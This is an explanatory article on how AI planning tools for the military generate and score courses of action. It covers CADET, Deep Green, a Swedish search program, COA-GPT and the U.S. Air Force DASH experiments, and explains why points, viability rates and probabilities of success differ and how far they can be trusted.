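# Choosing military actions by estimated probability of success: how AI planning systems score options, and how far the scores can be trusted

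## What does it mean to choose a military action by its probability of success?

In military planning, a course of action is a candidate plan for carrying out a mission. It states who does what, where and when. A headquarters usually drafts several, works out how each would fare against the enemy, and recommends one to the commander. Staff officers have long done this with maps, tables and argument. Armed forces are now also building decision-support systems, which are software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. Many of these systems score each plan and list the best-scoring one first.

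People often call that score the plan's chance of success. In some systems it is, but in others it is a total of points or the share of plans that experts think troops could carry out. This difference is easy to miss in a briefing, and a commander who misses it may mistake a score of 80 points for an 80% chance of winning.

### How a staff plans

The U.S. Army plans operations using the military decision-making process, which has seven steps. A headquarters receives a mission, analyses it, develops courses of action, tests them, compares them, gets the commander's approval for one, and writes the orders.

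In mission analysis, the staff reads the order from higher headquarters and works out which tasks it names, which further tasks those require, what limits apply and what the end state should be. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which publishes handbooks for Army units, warns that early mistakes cause more and more trouble as planning goes on.

Planners then sketch the ground, the enemy and their own units, and assign forces to each task. The U.S. Army's *ATP 5-0.2-1* (2020), a reference guide for staff officers, gives minimum ratios of strength for this purpose: three to one for a deliberate attack, one to three for a deliberate defence, and eighteen to one for the leading element of a penetration. According to the guide, a defender has better than a 51% chance of beating an attacker about three times as strong, so an attacker with the recommended three-to-one ratio has slightly less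 than an even chance of winning. The guide later describes such comparisons as "subjective at best". A plan must also be feasible with the resources at hand, acceptable in cost and risk, suitable to the problem (which includes being legal), distinguishable from the other plans, and complete. The staff drops or changes any plan that fails one of these tests.

The staff then tests the plans, and the best-known method is a war game played around a map. Officers speaking for the friendly units describe what they will do in the next few hours. The intelligence officer plays the enemy commander, realistically trying to win, and describes the enemy's reaction, which the friendly side then counters. Whoever runs the game rules on the result, commonly using a calculator that estimates losses from each side's combat power, and adjusts it for factors such as morale. The process is slow. The U.S. Army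 allows a moderately trained staff 30 to 45 minutes to lay out the opening positions, the same for the first turn, and 30 minutes for each later turn. Four turns therefore take two and a half to three hours, and for a brigade they cover a day of fighting or slightly more. Testing three plans against a single enemy plan would fill a working day. The guide recommends trying several enemy plans only "if time allows". It also mentions computer simulation as an alternative, but cautions that few staffs have the tools or the expertise.

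The staff compares the plans only after the war game, usually in a decision matrix, a table that rates each plan on criteria such as casualties or fuel. In one technique, planners score every plan from 1 (best) to 10 on each criterion and pick the plan with the lowest total. The Army warns that this can equate a gallon of fuel with a casualty. In another, they give the worst plan on each criterion 0 and the best 100, and space the rest in between. Planners may weight the criteria, or list advantages and disadvantages without using numbers. The staff then recommends a plan. The commander can accept it, change it or reject all the plans, and states how much risk he or she is willing to take.

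Software can do part of nearly every step. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (Park, Shim and Kim, 2026) outlines a South Korean design that covers the whole sequence. A language model reads the order and extracts the tasks. Other models combine maps, weather and sensor reports into a picture of the enemy. A generator produces candidate plans, a simulated war game tests each one against the most likely enemy plan, and the program recommends the one with the highest likelihood of success. The design is a proposal and has not been tried. The paper also states that present AI can generate all possible plans, which cannot be literally true, because ten units with five routes and four starting times each already allow about ten trillion combinations.

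Software lets a staff consider more plans. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, Gallitelli (2025) puts the human limit at two or three, while COA-GPT, an experimental program from the U.S. Army Research Laboratory that uses a large language model to draft plans, can produce dozens. In both designs, a commander still sets the purpose of the mission and makes the final choice.

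### The selection rule

Without the military detail, the procedure has four steps: generate a set of options, predict what would happen under each, score the predictions, and select the option with the best score. When the score is the probability of success, the last step is

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \in A} \; P(S \mid a, s, e)$$

Choosing a military action by its probability of success means picking, from a set of plans *A*, the plan *a* with the highest probability of success *S*, given the situation *s* and the enemy's behaviour *e*. Someone has to work out each of these terms.

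- *A* comes from the staff or from a generating program. The rule cannot find a plan that nobody put on the list.
- *S* is the event that the operation meets its success criterion, for instance "the battalion holds the crossing by 0600 with two-thirds of its strength left". The commander supplies the criterion, working from the order of the headquarters above.
- *s* covers the ground, the weather, and the strength and position of both sides. Intelligence officers and reports from friendly units supply it, and part of it is guesswork. Park and colleagues would have a generative model fill in enemy units that no one has seen, from the enemy's doctrine and the terrain.
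- *e* is what the enemy will do. The intelligence staff estimates it.
- *P* comes from a combat model, which is a set of rules or equations, usually run as a simulation, that predicts the result of fighting. Where there is no such model it comes from someone's judgement, or from a language model's.

The enemy's behaviour is the awkward term, because nobody on the friendly side controls it. Fixing it at the most likely enemy plan, as the South Korean design does, can change the answer. Suppose the enemy has a 60% chance of defending forward and a 40% chance of holding his tanks back for a counterattack. A northern plan succeeds 80% of the time against the forward defence and 20% of the time against the counterattack. A southern plan succeeds 70% and 60% of the time. Against the most likely enemy plan, north is better. Weighing both possibilities gives

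$$P(S \mid a, s) = \sum_{e} P(e \mid s)\, P(S \mid a, s, e)$$

which is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% for the northern plan and 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 66% for the southern one. Even this calculation treats the enemy rather like the weather, as something that does not depend on which plan the friendly side picks.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *JP 5-0 Executive Summary*, which summarizes American doctrine, calls for senior commanders to develop courses of action that identify costs, risks, resources and "probability of success or failure", but the Army's decision matrix does not produce such a probability.

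### Probability, points and viability

A probability of success is a prediction about real operations, and anyone with a record of their outcomes can check it. If a tool gives each of a hundred operations a 70% chance of success, about seventy of them should succeed.

A points total doesn't measure a plan's probability of success. COA-GPT, as Gallitelli describes it, awards 10 points for eliminating enemy forces or seizing key terrain and subtracts 10 for the loss or retreat of a friendly unit. Suppose the mission is to take a bridge. On such a scale, a plan that destroys six enemy units and loses two of its own but never reaches the bridge earns 40 points, while a plan that takes the bridge, destroys two enemy units and loses none earns only 30.

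A plan's score can also change when the plan and its chance of success stay the same. Under the Army technique that gives the worst plan 0 and the best 100 on each criterion, two plans with expected casualties of 40 and 41 score 100 and 0. If a third plan with 60 expected casualties is added, the second plan's score rises from 0 to 95.

Planners nevertheless treat point scores as probabilities of success. In *Risk-Decision Methodology*, Brender (2025), a retired Army major who has taught the planning process, has the staff list its two to four greatest risks, weight them, and pick the plan that removes the most weighted risk. He writes that this plan is the most likely to succeed if the data were good. That follows only if the weights match how much each risk contributes to the chance of failure, but Brender leaves the weights to the planner's discretion. Maathuis and Ambtman (2025), in *Fuzzy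 AHP Model for Courses of Action Comparison in Military Operations*, also describe comparison as a search for the option with the highest probability of mission success. Their model multiplies expert weights by expert marks on six criteria and adds up the products. One criterion is proportionality, the balance between military advantage and harm to civilians. The total cannot be a probability of success, because a plan deserves credit for sparing civilians even though this does not make it more likely to work.

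Viability is different again. A plan is viable if experts judge that troops could carry it out, whether or not it would win. The U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an account of an experiment called DASH 3, reports 97% "viability and tactical validity" for the best machine-generated plans, against 48% for plans by human staffs. These figures are pass rates, not chances of victory, since a force with a workable plan can still lose to a stronger enemy. A pass rate also gives little help in choosing between plans, because a staff with ten viable plans still has to pick one. The check is needed to rule out plans that would not work at all. After the preceding experiment, DASH-2, Breaking Defense (2025) reported that the software had drafted plans about 400 times faster than people, but that some of its plans would not have worked.

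### When is a probability a good one?

The usual test for a stated probability is calibration, which means that stated probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, it should snow on one in five of the occasions when weather forecasters give a 20% chance of snow (*A Probabilistic WxChallenge Proposal*, 2025).

A second measure, the Brier score, which dates from 1950, grades forecasts one by one. Write each forecast as a number *p* between 0 and 1, and each outcome *y* as 1 for success and 0 for failure. The score is the average squared gap over *N* forecasts:

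$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - y_i)^2$$

Lower Brier scores are better, and zero is perfect. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) notes that a forecaster who states anything other than his best estimate should expect a worse score.

Suppose three forecasters each give a probability of success for the same ten operations, of which five succeed and five fail.

| Forecaster | Forecasts for the five successes | Forecasts for the five failures | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
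|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ames | 80% four times, 20% once | 20% four times, 80% once | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Bell | 50% every time | 50% every time | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Cole | 95% every time | 75% every time | 0.28 | 0.25 | 0.28 |

Ames misses by 0.2 on eight forecasts and by 0.8 on two, so the squared gaps sum to 8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64 = 1.6, and the average is 0.16. Ames is also calibrated, because four of the five operations Ames gave an 80% chance succeeded, as did one of the five given a 20% chance.

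The two middle columns use Allan Murphy's 1973 method of splitting the Brier score into parts. Calibration error (Murphy's "reliability") is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the success rate of the operations given that probability. Resolution is the average squared gap between those success rates and the overall success rate, so it measures how well the forecaster separates likely successes from likely failures. The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution, plus a constant for the difficulty of the set of operations, which is 0.25 here.

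Bell is perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing, because every plan gets the same number. *Calibeating* (2022) gives the example of rain that falls every other day. A forecaster who always says 50% is as well calibrated as one who calls each day correctly, but the first has a Brier score of 1/4 and the second a perfect 0. Cole ranks the operations flawlessly, giving every success a higher number than every failure, but is poorly calibrated, since the operations at 75% all failed. Ranking depends only on the order of the numbers, while calibration depends on their size, so halving all of Cole's forecasts would not change the choice. *The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* (2020) likewise treats a miscalibrated forecast as one that may still hold valuable information.

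Which fault matters more depends on the decision. A commander who has to attack tomorrow and wants the best of four plans is better off with Cole, even though Cole has the worst Brier score in the table. If the commander can also wait, or has to decide how large a reserve to keep, relying on Cole is dangerous, because an estimate of 75% seems to justify attacking.

War makes both properties hard to check. A commander carries out one plan and never learns how the rejected ones would have turned out, so real operations can hardly ever confirm a ranking of plans for the same mission. Calibration is also hard to judge from a small number of operations. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gives each of five operations an 80% chance of success will see exactly four succeed only 41% of the time, and three or fewer 26% of the time. Ten operations would be too few to tell whether Ames is calibrated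 or lucky.

Anyone given a plan with a high probability of success should therefore ask whether the prediction *P* is right, whether the enemy can make it wrong by changing *e*, and whether *S*, success as the staff has defined it, is what the commander wants.

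## How does a program generate and score thousands of plans?

To choose among many plans, a program must generate candidates and predict how each would turn out. In early systems, the commander supplied the main idea of a plan and the program worked out the details. Newer systems also generate the main idea, either by trying thousands of variations or by prompting a language model.

### CADET and Deep Green

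CADET, the Course of Action Development and Evaluation Tool, grew out of research that the U.S. Army began to fund in the late 1990s. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (Kott, Budd and colleagues, 2016) describes how it turned a commander's sketch into a detailed plan. An officer entered between two and twenty main tasks, the units, the terrain and the expected enemy actions. CADET used stored rules to split each task into smaller ones, then assigned units, chose routes, and estimated losses and supplies. It worked through 10 to 20 activities at a time, so that each batch could be planned using the timings and losses from earlier ones. A finished plan could contain up to 500 actions, and an ordinary laptop produced it in about 20 seconds. A staff of three or four officers typically needed two to eight hours for the same job.

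The rules also covered enemy reactions. If one friendly unit had to pass through another's lines, CADET checked for enemy artillery within range, then added an enemy bombardment and friendly fire against those guns to the plan. It stopped after action, reaction and counteraction because its designers found anything further too uncertain to be worth planning. CADET didn't search for the best plan, and when a unit would arrive late or run out of supplies, the program finished the plan anyway and marked the problem for the officer to fix.

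Kott and colleagues compared CADET with human staffs on five brigade attacks from Army exercises. Each attack had a handwritten staff plan and a CADET plan that a retired officer had lightly edited. The researchers also made disguised copies, so that some staff plans looked machine-made and some CADET plans looked handmade, with spelling mistakes. Nine judges, mostly serving Army and Marine officers, each graded four plans on a scale of 1 to 10, where 5 meant the usual quality at the time. CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the staffs' plans averaged 4.4. A CADET plan took about 0.4 hours of human work, compared with about 16 hours for a staff plan.

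The difference in grades was not statistically significant, but nine judges graded only four plans each. Those 36 grades typically varied by about two points, so the test could not rule out a real difference of one point in either direction. The judges also saw the plans only on paper, where they graded how correct, feasible and complete each one was. Nobody fought the battles, so the grades don't measure how often the plans would have won.

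CADET filled in one plan at a time. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, wanted a program that would consider many possible futures, and named the project Deep Green. Nextgov's *The Network is the Battlefield* (2007) reported that the agency called for tools that would let a commander create options by sketching and speaking. The tools would then add the details and evaluate the results. USC Viterbi's *Beyond Chess* (2008) reported that Colonel John Surdu managed the project and that the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute had a $5.9 million share of the work.

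One part of Deep Green, Blitzkrieg, simulated the options of all sides and generated the futures that could follow. Another part, Crystal Ball, rated each future by how likely it was, how valuable it would be, and how much flexibility it would leave the commander. During an operation, Crystal Ball was to update the likelihoods from incoming reports, drop futures that had become implausible, and identify where the commander should plan next. Adding up the likelihoods of all the futures in which the mission succeeds could have given a real probability of success. According to Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA’s Commander’s Aid*, DARPA conceded that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-made plans, but it still meant to sponsor work on generating them.

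According to DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2010), the agency spent $10.9 million on Deep Green in fiscal 2009, expected to spend $19.3 million in 2010 and requested $17.7 million for 2011. It planned to test the system in exercises against a live, intelligent enemy and then hand it over to the Army. In its fiscal 2013 request, DARPA listed the completion of Deep Green as one reason for a smaller budget. This means that the agency's funding ended, but it isn't evidence that the tests took place or that the Army ever used the software.

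### Searching for a good placement

A recent program from the Swedish Defence Research Agency generates its own plans. *Autonomous generation of different courses of action in mechanized combat operations* (Schubert, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program positions the platoons of a mechanized battalion to stop an enemy advance across Rådmansö, on the Swedish coast. By military custom, the friendly side is blue and the enemy is red. Red has 13 platoons of armoured infantry and three of tanks. The map has 14 areas, or "boxes", where fighting can take place, and a plan assigns each blue platoon to a box.

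Sixteen platoons with 14 choices each allow 14^16 placements, or about 2.2 × 10^18. Many of these are duplicates, since swapping two identical platoons changes nothing. Without the duplicates, 13 infantry and three tank platoons still have about 5.8 billion placements, and a smaller force of eight infantry and two tank platoons has about 21 million. The program checks roughly ten plans a second, so checking all 21 million would take about 25 days.

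The program therefore tests only about 4,500 plans for ten platoons. It starts with 256 seed plans, using a statistical design called a nearly orthogonal Latin hypercube to spread them evenly across the possibilities. It simulates and ranks these plans, then uses the results to make new plans out of old ones.

The program uses a rank-based search for about 40% of the new plans. It draws one of the 256 plans at random, with better plans more likely to be drawn. The best plan has 256 chances in 32,896, and the worst has one. The program then picks a platoon at random and moves it to another box, with nearer boxes more likely to be chosen. The nearest box has a probability of 13/91, or about 14%, and the farthest 1/91, or about 1%.

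For the other 60%, the program uses a genetic algorithm, a method modelled on breeding. 95% of the time, it combines two plans, giving each platoon its box from one plan or the other with equal probability. If one plan has a good delaying force in the east and the other has a good main defence in the west, the combination may have both. The other 5% of the time, it moves a random platoon in a single plan to a random box.

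The program simulates each new plan, adds it to the list, and drops the worst of the 257 plans. It works in batches of twelve and stops when 17 batches in a row have added no new plan to the best 40. The search may not find the best possible plan, and because it makes random choices, two searches on the same problem can end with different plans. Schubert and colleagues chose the 40–60 mix by running the search 100 times at each of several settings and comparing the average results.

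### Playing out the battle

To score a plan, the program simulates the battle as a queue of events, each of which is either a platoon moving to a new box or a fight ending. Blue platoons drive to their boxes by the shortest route at 30 km/h. Red platoons follow routes and timings from a 2003 demonstration of intelligence software, in which no fighting took place. They fight any blue platoons they find in a box and otherwise drive on. If a blue platoon runs into red before reaching its own box, the program removes the platoon and penalizes the plan severely.

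The program uses loss tables from the U.S. Army's school at Fort Leavenworth to determine the results of fights. Every unit has a combat value, on a scale where a full-strength armoured battalion is worth about 1. The tables give each side's losses for a given ratio of combat values and type of fight. The type depends on which side arrived first and how long it had to prepare.

Suppose blue has prepared its defence, and red makes a deliberate attack with the same combat value. The table gives losses of 15% for blue and 40% for red, leaving them with 85% and 60% of their strength. Blue is now about 1.4 times as strong as red. The table has no column for that ratio, so the program interpolates between the nearest two, which gives further losses of about 13% and 50% of their remaining strength. That takes red just below 30% of its original strength, the point at which the program treats a unit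 as eliminated. Blue has about 74% of its original strength left. The calculation involves no chance, so the same starting conditions always produce the same result.

The tables have some odd steps. In this type of fight, a defender with twice the attacker's combat value inflicts 65% losses in a round, but one with three times the attacker's value inflicts only 30%. A program that tries thousands of placements may favour ones that benefit from such quirks.

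When blue wins a fight, its surviving platoons can move on to another box. The program tries random redeployments, up to 40 for each survivor, plays each one out to the end of the battle, and keeps the one with the best result. This choice relies on exactly where red will go and how the later fights will end, which a real commander couldn't know.

Schubert and colleagues leave out the effects of terrain and weather on combat, so a platoon on a wooded ridge fights no better than one in an open field. Red's platoons also keep to their routes however the battle develops, so they never go around a strong position. An enemy who did could defeat a plan that scored well.

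### From the result to a recommendation

At the end of the battle, the program calculates a score from the combat value that each side has left:

$$X = 1.1\,R - 0.2\,B$$

*R* is red's remaining combat value, which represents the force that could break through, and *B* is blue's. Lower scores are better, and Schubert and colleagues count any score below zero as a victory for blue.

The stated priority is to stop red first and save blue's forces second, but a weighted sum does not guarantee this. Suppose one plan stops every red platoon and leaves blue with a combat value of 0.2. It scores −0.2 × 0.2 = −0.04. Another plan lets one undamaged red infantry platoon through, worth about 0.04, but leaves blue with 0.5. It scores 1.1 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.056. The program would recommend the second plan because its score is lower, and would count it as a victory even if the order was to let nobody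 past, which the plan fails to do.

By this measure, blue needs seven platoons to stop red's 16. Red has more than twice as many platoons but only about 1.7 times the combat value, because the tables value a red infantry platoon at 65% of a blue one. The best plan for seven platoons places one infantry platoon in box 8, where it delays the attackers, and five in box 12, where they win the deciding fight. With ten platoons, a search took an average of 456 seconds on twelve processor cores. A commander short of time could stop the search early and use the best plan found so far.

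Many of the top plans are nearly identical. If the program showed only the best one, the commander could only accept or reject it, and Schubert and colleagues worry that some commanders would then ignore the system. The program therefore groups plans with similar placements and scores, and shows the best plan in each group. With seven platoons it found 51 groups, only two of which contained winning plans. With ten platoons it found 44 groups, and more of them contained winning plans.

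The groups are useful even to a commander who has already chosen the top plan, because the plan leaves more room for mistakes when many different placements win. If almost every other placement loses, a platoon that ends up in the wrong box could lead to defeat.

### A language model as the planner

In the Swedish program, a plan is only a list of boxes, and the search can change it one platoon at a time. COA-GPT instead has a language model write whole plans from a briefing. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) tested it with versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 that are now long out of date, so their results do not show what current models can do. COA-GPT reached a field trial in 2026, but the 2024 experiment shows how the method works.

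The model receives the mission, a description of the terrain, a list of every unit with its position, and a few lines of Army doctrine on ways to attack and defend. It must give each friendly unit one of two commands: move to a point and fight anything on the way, or attack a particular enemy unit. It also names the plan and explains the idea behind it. An officer can ask for changes in ordinary language, and the model rewrites the plan.

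A modified version of the computer game StarCraft II simulates the resulting plan. In the test scenario, an American task force of 16 units must cross a river, destroy 17 enemy units and seize an objective called Lion. The game's siege tanks, with adjusted range, speed, damage and health, stand in for Abrams tanks.

The score rises or falls by 10 points for each unit destroyed. It also rises by 10 when a friendly unit crosses a bridge and falls by 10 when one retreats across it. Taking Lion earns no points, even though it is the mission's final aim. In his critique of COA-GPT, Gallitelli warns against relying too heavily on quantitative measures.

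Goecks and Waytowich compared COA-GPT with a human expert and with programs that had learned the scenario by reinforcement learning, playing it repeatedly and adjusting their behaviour to earn more points. One program started from a single human demonstration and trained on 112,000 simulated battles. COA-GPT needed no such training and wrote a plan in seconds.

For each version of COA-GPT, the researchers generated five plans and ran each one ten times. The text-only version scored higher on average than all the reinforcement-learning programs, even without human feedback. A version that also received a map image scored about the same as those programs. After human feedback, the best version came within 3.4% of the human expert's average score.

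The first feedback comment told the model to send both friendly aviation units against the enemy's aviation unit. The second told it to send only the scout unit to one bridge, and to split the remaining ground forces into two groups to attack the enemy's two artillery units. Much of the tactical thinking in the improved plans therefore came from people. The results show that the model could follow such advice, but not that it would have found those ideas itself.

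COA-GPT also lost more friendly units than the other methods, while destroying about as many enemy units as the reinforcement-learning programs. Goecks and Waytowich suggest that it lost more units because it gave each unit one order at the start, whereas the human expert and the learning programs could issue new orders throughout the battle. The human expert lost the fewest units and destroyed the most.

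The enemy in these battles followed a script. Its ground units moved to fixed positions at the river crossings and fired when friendly units came within range, while its aviation unit flew a fixed patrol. Goecks and Waytowich intend to replace this with an enemy commander who has intentions and strategies. Until then, a high score means that a plan worked against one predictable defence.

### From repeated runs to a probability

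The Swedish score and COA-GPT's points can rank plans, but neither is a probability of success. To obtain one, a program can simulate the same plan many times with chance events and count how often it succeeds. This is a Monte Carlo estimate. If *k* of *n* runs meet the success criterion, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{k}{n}$$

Repeated runs of a plan have to differ in ways that could affect the result. Running the Swedish simulation 1,000 times for one plan would produce much the same battle each time, because red's routes and the results of the fights never change. To vary the runs, its designers would first have to decide what they are unsure about, such as red's route, its arrival time or the losses in each fight, and how likely each possibility is. The computer would then draw new values for every run. The final percentage would depend on the designers' choices as well as on the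 plan.

It also depends on luck, since another set of runs would give a slightly different count. For a reasonably large number of independent runs, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

With 700 successes in 1,000 runs, the estimate is 70% and the margin is 1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000), or about 3 percentage points. Halving the margin takes four times as many runs, which requires a lot of computing time when there are thousands of plans. The table shows how long it would take to score 4,500 plans at the Swedish program's speed.

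| Runs per plan | Margin for an estimate of 70% | Time for 4,500 plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | no useful estimate | 8 minutes |
| 100 | 9 points | 13 hours |
| 1,000 | 3 points | 5 days |
| 10,000 | 1 point | 53 days |

A program can get around this by scoring every plan quickly and doing repeated runs only for the most promising ones. At the same speed, 1,000 runs for each of 20 plans would take about 34 minutes.

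Plans with similar scores are hard to rank. If one plan succeeds in 700 of 1,000 runs and another in 670, the margin of error on the difference is about 4 percentage points, more than the 3-point gap. Analysts can reduce this problem by using the same random draws for both plans, so that they face the same weather, breakdowns and enemy routes in each run.

Runs that closely resemble each other add little information. Each version of COA-GPT was tested in 50 runs, ten for each of five plans. Goecks and Waytowich note that StarCraft II is mostly deterministic and that most of the variation came from differences between the plans. The ten runs of each plan were therefore nearly identical, so the averages are based largely on five plans.

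The margin of error covers only sampling error, which comes from using a limited number of runs, and not mistakes in the simulation. Suppose the simulation makes the enemy's artillery too weak, so that a plan succeeds in 70% of simulated battles but would succeed in only 55% of real ones. A million runs would shrink the margin to a tenth of a percentage point, but the estimate would still be 15 points too high.

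### Long chains of steps

Without a simulation, planners can estimate a chance for each step of a plan and multiply. This often gives a much lower number than people expect. If a plan has ten steps that all have to work, and each has an independent 95% chance of working, the whole plan has a chance of

$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The plan fails four times in ten, even though each step looks safe. Each step would need about a 99% chance of success for the whole plan to have a 90% chance.

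Small errors in the estimates for each step also compound. If each step of a ten-step plan has a true 90% chance of success, the plan has about a 35% chance. Overestimating each step by 5 points raises the plan's estimate to about 60%, which is 25 points too high.

The steps of a military operation are rarely independent. If a plan needs ten steps to work and each has a 95% chance, the plan's chance depends on how often the steps fail together. If they always succeed or fail together, for example because they all need helicopters that fog can ground, the plan has a 95% chance. If no two steps ever fail on the same occasion, it has a 50% chance. A planner who knows only each step's chance therefore knows only that the plan's chance is between 50% and 95%. To narrow that range, the planner has to estimate each step's chance given that the earlier ones have worked.

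CADET stops after three moves, and the same arithmetic supports that limit. If each predicted move has a 70% chance of happening as expected, a chain of three has a 34% chance and a chain of five only 17%, so detailed preparations for the fifth move would usually be wasted.

Giving each of the ten steps a backup raises the plan's chance of success from 60% to about 98%, if each backup also works 95% of the time, independently of the original. A step then fails only when both actions fail, which happens one time in 400. A program that scores only a fixed sequence of actions leaves this benefit out of its estimate.

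### Looking further ahead

Tree search accounts for the different ways a battle could unfold by representing it as a tree. Each branch is something that could happen next, and it leads to a new situation with branches of its own. The program calculates the value of each situation by working backwards from the ends of the tree. Where chance decides what happens next, it averages the values of the branches, weighted by their probabilities. Where the friendly commander decides, it takes the highest value.

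Suppose a battalion can attack now with a 60% chance of success, or send out scouts first. The scouts have a 50% chance of finding an unguarded crossing, where an attack would succeed 90% of the time. If they find nothing, the commander can still attack as planned, with a 40% chance because the enemy is now alert, or take a longer route with a 50% chance. The program works backwards from this last decision and picks the longer route because its chance of success is higher. Although scouting captures nothing itself, it raises the overall chance of success to 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 50% = 70%, compared with 60% for attacking now.

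Checking every plan is difficult because the number of possible combinations multiplies with each turn. If each side has ten options per turn, one turn has 100 possible combinations and four turns have 100 million. Kott and colleagues acknowledge that to be sure an action was the best, CADET would have had to explore the whole tree of possibilities, except for branches it could safely rule out. They chose not to do this so that the program would be fast and officers could follow its reasoning.

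Monte Carlo tree search explores only part of the tree. It plays out simulated battles one at a time and uses the results so far to decide which branch to try next. In a common version, the program chooses the branch with the highest value of

$$\frac{w}{n} + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N}{n}}$$

Here *w* is the number of successes on that branch, *n* is the number of times the program has tried it, *N* is the number of tries on all the branches at that point, and *c* sets how much the program explores. The fraction is larger for branches that have succeeded more often, and the square root is larger for branches with fewer tries. Suppose one attack has succeeded in 60 of 100 tries and another in 5 of 10. With *c* at 1.4, their scores are 0.90 and 1.46, so the program next tries the second attack, although its success rate so far is lower. As the tries accumulate, most of them go to the branches that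 keep succeeding.

A program can also save time by looking only a few moves ahead instead of playing every battle to the end. It then uses a learned value estimate, a formula that predicts the final result from the situation at that point. To produce one, developers simulate many battles, record the situations along the way and how each battle ended, and train a neural network to predict the endings. The network can learn to estimate a probability of success if the training data record success or failure, but it learns to predict points if the data record points.

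The reinforcement-learning programs in the COA-GPT comparison used an estimate of the second kind. In their training method, actor-critic learning, one part learns to choose actions and another, the critic, learns to predict how many points will follow. The critic's predictions depend on its training battles. If the enemy held the same river crossings in all of them, the critic has learned nothing about what happens when the enemy leaves those crossings. Goecks and Waytowich similarly say that the reinforcement-learning programs as a whole need retraining when the forces or the terrain change.

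## What have armed forces tested and used?

COA-GPT and the Swedish program began as research projects, and no real mission depended on their plans. In 2025, the U.S. Air Force began testing planning software with serving personnel under time pressure, holding three experiments called Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In 2026, the United States went to war with Iran and used software to help choose thousands of targets.

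### The DASH experiments

DASH-1 ran for two weeks in Las Vegas in April 2025, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The participants were battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reported the Air Force's claim that AI had made planning seven times faster, with no more mistakes than people made. The claim is hard to assess because the article leaves out how the Air Force counted mistakes and how many plans it compared.

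DASH-2 followed that summer. The task was to choose the best available weapon system for destroying an already identified target. According to the official account, Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, seven teams of developers, six from companies and one from the Air Force, first watched battle managers work without software. The teams had two weeks to build their tools. The organizers then compared crews using the tools with crews working without them.

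Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the project, told reporters that the software generated 10 plans in about 8 seconds, while human staff generated three in about 16 minutes. From these figures, Breaking Defense calculated that the software was 400 times as fast. That calculation leaves out the time needed to check the plans. If an officer spent a minute checking each of the software's plans, and the staff's plans needed no check, 10 checked plans would take about 10 minutes and the software would be about five times as fast as the staff.

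Checking is even harder when software produces more options than staff have time to read. Two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. At ten seconds each, one person would need almost 17 hours to look through 6,000 solutions. Without a reliable way to rank the options, a staff would have to ignore most of them.

In the official account, Henley reports that the software's accuracy was "on par with human performance", but General Claude said that the plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". Both statements can be true, because people also make unworkable plans, but Henley doesn't define accuracy or give the human error rate. As an example of the subtle errors, General Claude described a tool choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather, when the sensor might not detect the target.

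In one case, according to Henley, a single change to the algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%, so at least two-thirds of the errors had the same cause. An error with a shared cause can affect every option, so a long list of options may not protect a commander against it. For example, a tool that does not account for cloud may recommend the wrong weapon in all ten of its plans.

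The DASH-3 experiment, in September 2025, required complete courses of action and included Canadian and British personnel. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* describes some of the problems: planning an airstrike, redirecting aircraft whose home base was damaged, investigating a strange electromagnetic signal, and protecting a disabled, drifting Navy ship. The human planners typically took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, while the software took less than one.

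The 97% pass rate for viability came from the best of several tools, while the 48% rate covered the human planners as a group. The published accounts don't give the other tools' pass rates, so they don't show how a typical tool compared with a typical staff.

The conditions also made the task hard for people. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the project, told Breaking Defense that the Air Force had deliberately taken them outside their normal training. Most knew air operations but also had to plan for space, cyber and electronic warfare, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training. They received about 20 pages of unfamiliar material and often forgot or misremembered it under pressure. The company behind the best tool, however, had reorganized the spreadsheets and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use.

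The result still has some value, because staffs in a real war also face unfamiliar problems when they are tired and short of time, and software that stores every missile's range would help them. But the experiment doesn't show that the software would beat an experienced staff working on a familiar problem with its usual classified data.

The Air Force judged the plans itself. The accounts don't identify the judges or the companies, define a viable plan, or give the number of plans. A pass rate of 97% could mean 29 plans out of 30 or 291 out of 300, and 29 out of 30 would be much weaker evidence. The accounts also don't mention whether the judges knew which plans came from machines. In the CADET experiment, Kott and colleagues disguised the plans so that judges could not easily tell.

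The rise from 70% in DASH-2 to 97% in DASH-3 also doesn't measure progress on the same problem, because the tasks were different. The DASH-3 simulation could not fully represent weather, the source of the general's example of a bad plan. According to the U.S. Air Force, people added events such as airfield closures by hand. Ohlund said his team saw no hallucinations, meaning false or irrelevant output, but that doesn't establish how the tools would handle weather.

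The probabilities in the experiment were inputs. The briefing material listed each weapon's chance of defeating a given target. If one missile has an 80% chance of destroying a radar, two have a 96% chance, provided their results are independent. The strike's chance of success also depends on whether the aircraft reach the launch point, whether the radar is where the planners think it is, and whether destroying it achieves what the commander wants.

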